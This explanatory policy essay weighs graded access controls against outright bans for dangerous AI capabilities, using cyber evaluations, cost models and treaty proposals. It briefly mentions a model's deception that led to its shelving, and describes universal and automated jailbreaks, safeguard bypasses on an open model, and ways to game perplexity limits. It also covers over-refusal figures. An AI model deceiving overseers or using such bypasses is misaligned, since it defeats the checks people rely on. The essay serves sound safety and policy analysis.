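| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took just over five hours and cost about $50. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its simulations before.

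All twelve runs succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and all took place on one network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out other limits. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, like an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show.

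A second outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported a large but less complete improvement in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

The low price may matter as much as the success rate. In April, Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500 per success on AISI's earlier network, while a human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. AISI estimates that the expert would need about 20 hours, which would raise the human cost to between $2,500 and $3,800, about the same as the AI's cost in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's cost of $168 on a harder network, Zero Energy, is far lower, though nobody has measured how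 long a human expert would need to break into that network.

These tests measure what would be available if the gate disappeared. They don't measure how much of it gets through the gate.

### How hard the gates are to defeat

AISI also tries to defeat companies' safeguards. It has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, but finding jailbreaks has become much harder for some subjects. AISI reports that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, says the time rose from roughly ten minutes to seven hours.

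The improvement came from deliberate investment, such as in separate classifiers, rather than from models becoming more capable, so it varies by subject. Getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biology requests but much less for other harmful subjects. A company's strong result in biology is therefore poor evidence of how well its cybersecurity safeguards work.

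Some models have safeguards that are easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but regardless of their results, an attacker who has a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards.

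Figures like these do not directly give a leak rate. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but its true leak rate could be well above or below 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 26 times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. But a long attack needs many answers, and repeated attempts may attract attention. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk, so each failure could make the next attempt harder.

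Expert hours don't measure harm directly either. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 900 would give up after an hour, 90 after five hours, and ten never. Raising the effort required from ten minutes to seven hours stops 990 of them, but if the other ten would have caused half of the total harm, it prevents only half of the harm.

The effort may also be needed only once, because a person who finds a jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it until the developer fixes the gap. Automation could reduce the effort further. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even without sharing or automation, seven hours of an expert's time at Bowley's rates would cost $875 to $1,330. That is a lot of money for a bored teenager, but a gang that expects a large ransom could easily pay it.

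Making misuse take 40 times as much effort probably stops most casual attempts, and it gives the developer more time to notice the rest, but it doesn't necessarily reduce harm 40-fold.

### How long a gate matters

Restricting access to a hosted model removes less risk once an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, generally matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

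The latest figure is similar. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI, the lag across all abilities has averaged four months since January 2026.

Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest, because developers can train on public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. An open model can also match an older closed model and still trail the best ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

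According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the closed models can handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as models six to seven months behind them can.

A developer that restricts access to each new model can keep attackers about half a year behind, but it can't keep any particular ability from them for much longer than that. The value of the restriction therefore depends on whether defenders repair their systems during those months. Once an open model can do the same work, the developer has a good reason to loosen the restriction, because it then stops few attackers and still hinders everyone else.

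### What legitimate users lose

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many it refuses. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose, and a refused homework question counts as much as a refused repair to a hospital network. Anthropic's fallback figure for Fable 5 covers real use, but it leaves out people who stopped asking because they expected a refusal.

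OpenAI's models complete 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity tasks for the public and 95% for its most trusted users, so unapproved professionals can't use them for most of this work. These rates don't measure how much of the work those professionals would have done or what it would have been worth.

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the best evidence on delayed access. Independent researchers without access to Mythos Preview moved much of their effort to companies outside the programme, so the fall in their reports to participating firms overstates the loss to society.

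AISI's own engineers provide a small example of what defenders can gain. They spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test version of their research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. If a gate had delayed that work by six months, the mistake might have remained during that time. But AISI doesn't report how much of the work an ordinary public model could have done.

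Defenders can switch models too. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Suppose the newest model would save a company $10,000 a month on security and an open one would save it $8,000. A three-month wait for the newest model then costs the company $6,000, instead of the $30,000 it would lose without the open model. Open models therefore reduce both a gate's effectiveness against attackers and its cost to defenders. These effects don't necessarily offset each other, since a critic quoted in the same article points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

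### An estimate for cybersecurity

In the earlier formula, a gate is better than open access if the harm it stops exceeds the benefit it blocks plus its running cost. Some of that harm would happen anyway through other tools, so we can multiply it by the marginal share, m, which is the fraction that wouldn't. The harm removed is then m(1 − L)D, where L is the leak rate and D is the harm from unrestricted exploit writing. As before, the model's total benefit is 100 units a year.

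The time open-weight models take to catch up gives a rough value for m. Suppose 80% of the harm is marginal until an open model catches up and 10% is marginal afterwards. Averaged over a year, m is 48% if the lag is 6.5 months. It would be 33% with a four-month lag and 68% with a ten-month one.

| Quantity | Favourable to the gate | Middle | Unfavourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit harm (D) | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | Guess |
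| Marginal share (m) | 90% | 50% | 10% | Open-weight lag and guesses |
| Leak rate (L) | 5% | 10% | 40% | Jailbreak tests |
| Legitimate exploit work lost | 2 | 5 | 10 | Guess, depending on vetting |
| Loss from false positives | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Company figures and guesses |
| Overhead | 1 | 3 | 5 | Guess |

With the middle values, the gate removes 18 units of harm and 8.9 units of benefit, or about two units of harm for each unit of benefit. It is worth having if unrestricted exploit writing would do more than about 20 units of harm, equal to a fifth of the model's total benefit.

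Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Quantity changed | Harm removed per unit lost |
|---|---|
| Exploit harm | 0.5 to 51 |
| Marginal share | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Legitimate exploit work lost | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Overhead | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Leak rate | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| False positives | 1.4 to 2.2 |

The amount of harm attackers would do with an unrestricted model matters far more than any other quantity, and it has the least evidence. The Zero Energy results show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into one network cheaply, but not how many criminals would use it, how often real defenders would stop them, or how much damage would follow. The marginal share is the second most important quantity. Within these ranges, only these two quantities could each, by itself, make the gate do more harm than good.

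Reducing the leak rate from 10% to 5% would remove only one more unit of harm, a small effect given how much attention jailbreaks get. But the range of leak rates comes from tests, which may not predict how often real attackers succeed. If a few persistent criminals caused most of the harm and got through, the leak rate could be 80%, and the gate would remove only about 0.4 units of harm per unit of benefit lost.

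Counting marginal risk also changes the comparison with a ban. When exploit harm is 1,000 and the other inputs take their middle values, 50 units of marginal harm get through the gate. The gate also reduces the benefit by 8.9 units, and ordinary coding and repair still cause the 6 units of harm from the earlier example. That leaves a net benefit of about 35 units out of 100, compared with none under a ban. The earlier example favoured the ban at this level of harm because it assumed that a ban would prevent all of the harm, whereas here half of it happens whatever the developer does.

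These results are only as accurate as the guesses they rely on. AISI's tests measure ability and effort, and the companies' figures measure blocked requests. Neither measures the harm avoided per unit of benefit lost, and no published study seems to.

### An experiment that could measure it

A researcher could estimate several of the missing quantities in one trial by asking people with moderate computer skills to attack a simulated company. The researcher would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would have the internet and the best open-weight model. The second would also have a gated version of the newest model, and the third an ungated one.

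Suppose 20% of the first group, 26% of the second and 80% of the third succeeded. The newest model would then raise the success rate by six percentage points with its gate and by 60 without it, so the leak rate would be 6/60, or 10%. The marginal share would be 75%, because 60 of the third group's 80 points depend on the newest model.

The researcher could then give three groups of defenders the same tools and ask them to find and repair flaws. If 70% of the defenders with the ungated model finished in time, compared with 64% of those with the gated one, the gate would have reduced the repair rate by six percentage points. Using the same simulated company for both halves of the experiment would make it easier to weigh the repairs lost against the break-ins prevented.

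The trial would need about 770 people per group to reliably distinguish a 26% success rate from 20%. AI agents could replace some of the attackers at much lower cost, but they wouldn't show when a person would give up. The network would also need live defenders, which Zero Energy didn't have, and strict isolation from the internet.

No simulation can show how many real criminals would try, but researchers could study this using changes that companies make anyway. Anthropic has so many applicants for vetted access that some must wait, so it could randomise the order among equally qualified organisations and compare how many in the early and waiting groups suffer serious break-ins over the next year. If 10% normally do, detecting a fall to 7% would take about 1,350 organisations in each group, and the second group would have to wait a full year. That wait could leave them exposed, so a shorter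 trial would have to use a faster measure, such as how long organisations take to repair known flaws.

Changes to the gates could also help show how much risk they remove. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier at the end of June, for example, and other companies changed their gates on different dates. If developers shared these dates and their misuse records with an independent body, it could check whether attacks stopped, moved to other models, or continued as before after each change.

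## When is a yes-or-no rule better?

Measuring a gate and then adjusting it means learning from mistakes, which works only if society can survive them. People who favour yes-or-no rules think the most capable AI could cause harm too large or too permanent for this approach. They also doubt that anyone can separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest, check complicated rules in a rival country, or stop those rules from weakening over time.

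### When a small leak is too much

When the harm behind a gate doubles, the acceptable leak rate halves, so for an extreme harm the acceptable rate may be too low for any test to confirm. The risk also accumulates over time, so a gate with a 0.1% chance each year of letting a catastrophe through has about a 5% chance of doing so over 50 years.

But bans can fail too, because they may not cover every developer. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe without a gate, or 0.2% with one. If one company gave up AI and the other four ran without gates, the total chance would be about 8% a year. If all five used gates, it would be about 1%. If all five obeyed a ban, it would be zero. Extreme harm is therefore a good argument for a ban that covers nearly everyone who could cause it, but a poor one for a single company stopping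 alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause in AI development, calling it infeasible and arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei also objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it. According to the essay, Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

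### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is hard to do by degrees, because the release becomes permanent once one person downloads them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years if published, and 8 a year if hosted. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 60 units of harm a year. After one year of use, the developer learns whether it is dangerous and can withdraw it only if it was hosted.

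| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish at once | 20 |
| Host for five years, unless it proves dangerous | 30.8 |
| Host for one year, then publish if it proves safe | 38 |

Here it is best to delay the irreversible step rather than rule it out. A real developer would learn less from the year of hosting, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy and use it in ways that a hosted model would refuse.

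The wait also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, and in cybersecurity open-weight models have been only about half a year behind. A rule against publishing certain models therefore has to apply to every developer who could publish one, which means the American and Chinese governments would both have to impose it.

### Abilities that may not come apart

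Developers may be unable to give a model useful abilities without also giving it harmful ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques behind AI's different abilities are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw will usually understand it well enough to exploit one.

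A gate can still allow some uses of an ability and block others, even when nobody can separate those uses inside the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had identical weights, but only one would write exploits for its users. Developers can also choose, to some extent, which abilities to strengthen after the first stage of training. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work.

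Neither reply helps when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, as with the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Indivisibility is therefore a stronger argument for binary control when developers can't trust a model than when criminals might misuse it.

### Rules that rivals can check

If the United States and China each promised to block dangerous requests, each would need access to the other's models and traffic to check that the promise was kept. Neither is likely to allow that. Large training runs are easier to check because they need a lot of hardware.

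Suppose one AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the size at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, would take 10,000 chips about 29 days. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a building with 10,000 chips. A site with 100 chips would be much easier to hide, but the same run would take nearly eight years there.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a worldwide moratorium that relies on this advantage and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

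But the number of operations is only a stand-in for what the model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the secret site could match the original run in three and a half months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. Restricting research would be hard to enforce, because an idea for a better method can be short enough to send in an email.

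### Loosening by small steps

A granular system has many settings, and a company under pressure can relax each one a little. If it revises its policy five times and accepts 20% more risk each time, it ends up accepting about two and a half times as much risk as it did at first. Few people would protest any one of those changes. Most changes to the requirements in Anthropic's safety policy loosened them. An absolute ban at least makes the first exception easy to notice.

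Binary rules don't necessarily last longer, though. Anthropic's promise to pause training was close to a yes-or-no rule, and the company dropped it in a single rewrite. Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks. Loosening a rule is also sometimes right, such as when a better classifier lets a developer unblock homework questions about biology. A regulator could guard against drift by comparing every change with the original rule instead of the latest version, so that five small changes would be judged by their combined effect.

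### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. It lists an unusual mix of supporters, including Steve Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the AI pioneer Hinton.

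The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text of a call to ban building superintelligence. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. One scientist who signed stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not for a temporary pause as in 2023.

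The ban would leave existing AI tools alone, so it would give up much less than a ban on all AI. But the statement includes no way to measure either of its conditions. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe and 60% of voters in half of the world's countries agreed, people could argue indefinitely about whether the ban should end. Superintelligence is also hard to ban because it may be recognisable only once it exists. Developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a workable ban has to begin before then.

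### What a treaty would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has drafted a treaty containing such a ban. The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the treaty's first article. Countries that joined could not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, they also could not permit activities that "materially advance toward" it. They would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent countries outside the treaty from building it.

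Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out a fuller version for MIRI:

- **What it bans:** Training runs above set limits on computation, and research that either advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Current AI applications that are safe stay available.
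- **How countries check:** They track AI chips and verify what the chips are doing. For research, they combine legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification.
- **What ends it:** AI development can resume when it no longer risks human extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious groups.

This approach applies a yes-or-no rule to the most advanced AI and is permissive below that level, and its limits on computation give inspectors a quantity to measure. The research ban is harder to enforce because a government would have to judge which papers and experiments advance towards superintelligence, and a simple rule is supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

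Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once. They warned that better AI or new development methods could weaken it, and they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. A year later, the risk from technical progress is probably greater.

The case for a treaty also requires more than showing that superintelligence would be disastrous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* points out that a government would also have to believe that a treaty is the best way to avoid the disaster and that it must act now. The paper finds that the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the first. A government considering granular alternatives would most want evidence for these two.

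### Adapting instead of forbidding

A different response is to assume that capable AI will spread and to prepare society for it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years take only AI's power seriously. The essay puts some of the industry's harshest critics in the same group because they rely on slowing capabilities to keep people safe. People who want to fit AI around existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously.

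Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, they say AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so somebody should work out how to speed up testing without making it careless. They favour many defences against AI's risks and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

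Resilience has an advantage over every gate and ban described so far, because it works against attackers whichever model they use. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within an hour is safer from criminals who use Mythos, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all.

But it is slow, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws from Project Glasswing shows. And a society can't recover from a harm that kills everyone, so anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will want something more. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time. They object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

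### Limits based on how well a model predicts

Several proposals from November and December 2026 fall between a ban and full speed. One, from Pachocki, would build shared safety standards around perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until people could understand and monitor AI to a specified standard. Each limit is binary, but the limits would move as safety research advanced.

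The measure misses a lot. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict data. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that this was one of three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's own score for general ability:

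| OpenAI model | Pretraining result | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game, because a developer can train a model to score worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model built never to write the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still do almost any job.

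A subtler version would work too. If a model with a perplexity of 4 gave one text fragment in every thousand a probability of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, its perplexity would rise to about 5, and hardly anyone would notice a difference in use. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure that auditors could always tell a trick from a genuine change of method.

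Third, Kaplan warns that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the risk of a model learning the wrong goals may be greater. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. A company that later broke the limit could then catch up very quickly.

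Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models of a given perplexity have gained ability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

That would still be a large effect for one number. Larsen and colleagues support the idea despite its faults, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a first standard would give companies something to improve. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would make the limit harder to game, but also harder for a rival to check.

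### Why six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

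The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to compare when AI would reach a given capability level with and without a policy. It reports a median because the model's inputs are very uncertain.

The result is small because the delay stops one activity at one company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic's research and development continued. Its staff and AI agents could still test ideas, improve training methods and use existing models, so the January run would start from a better position than a November run. Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks, so in the model this other work makes up for nearly all of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly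 longer.

The same group's model gives larger effects for measures that affect research itself. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve future models, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, independently ran the group's model on these waiting periods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and accept a cap on the share used to make AI more capable.

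| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
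| 15% cap on chips for capability research | Runaway AI progress | About a year |

A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which Gould and Bostock explain is only slightly worse. The cap has a larger effect because it reduces computing power for as long as it lasts. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about AI research done mostly by AI, which nobody has yet observed, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

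The forecast also measures something other than Anthropic's main purpose. Using the six weeks to make the company's weights much harder to steal could make the delay worthwhile, even if it postponed nothing.

Critics think slowing down doesn't address the real problem. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not be enough, and Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody can see the edge at any speed, but slowing down does help if researchers can use the time to find out where the edge is. The two sides mainly disagree about whether they can. Lifland expects this to take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants companies to pause research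 as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Without such tools, governments that wanted to stop in an emergency could not reliably check that others had stopped too.

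### A few bans inside a graded system

Most working systems mix granular and binary control. The EU's AI Act bans a few practices and grades the rest by risk. Utah's acne AI can gain more independence, but it can never prescribe isotretinoin. Anthropic gives vetted security teams different levels of access and forbids extortion at every level.

Amodei's outline for legislation has the same structure. Companies would assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit independent evaluators. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei points out that AI's role in AI research is a matter of degree, from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human involvement or understanding, and aims to draw a firm line somewhere before that last stage. Lifland agrees that the government should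 be able to block models, but he expects the judgements to be contested because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

A ban on one use of a hosted model is still a gate in practice, since the model may be capable of that use and somebody may get past the block. But a ban allows no exceptions. Suppose a forbidden use could do 1,000 units of harm, and legitimate experts would gain 1 unit from an exception. The exception is worth making only if it raises the leak rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. It would be hard to show that any vetting programme was that accurate, so it makes sense to refuse everyone. If the use could do only 10 units of harm, the exception could raise the leak rate by almost 10 percentage points and still be worth making.

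These conditions help decide where to put the absolute rules:

| Question | Favours a yes-or-no rule | Favours granular control |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst outcome? | Extreme or permanent | Limited and repairable |
| How useful is the restricted activity? | Little legitimate use | Large benefits for many people |
| Where does the danger come from? | The model's own behaviour | Particular requests or users |
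| Can anyone reverse the decision? | No, as with published weights | Yes, as with hosted access |
| Who checks compliance? | Rivals with little access | A company or regulator that can see what users do |

A yes-or-no rule also has to restrict the people who could do the damage. If they can get the same ability elsewhere, the rule mostly restricts everyone else.

The answers often conflict. Exploits can do great damage, but defenders need to write them too, and a developer can tell many of its users apart, so vetted access suits this capability while the developer hosts the model. The developer can't vet people who use published weights, so its only choice there is whether and when to publish them.

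An absolute rule works better if the people who write it decide in advance what would end it. California told Waymo it could return to freeways once it showed it had fixed the problem. The proposed ban on superintelligence has no end condition that definite, partly because nobody yet knows what would count as convincing evidence of safety. Its supporters could start by naming the tests a developer would have to pass and the body that would judge the results.
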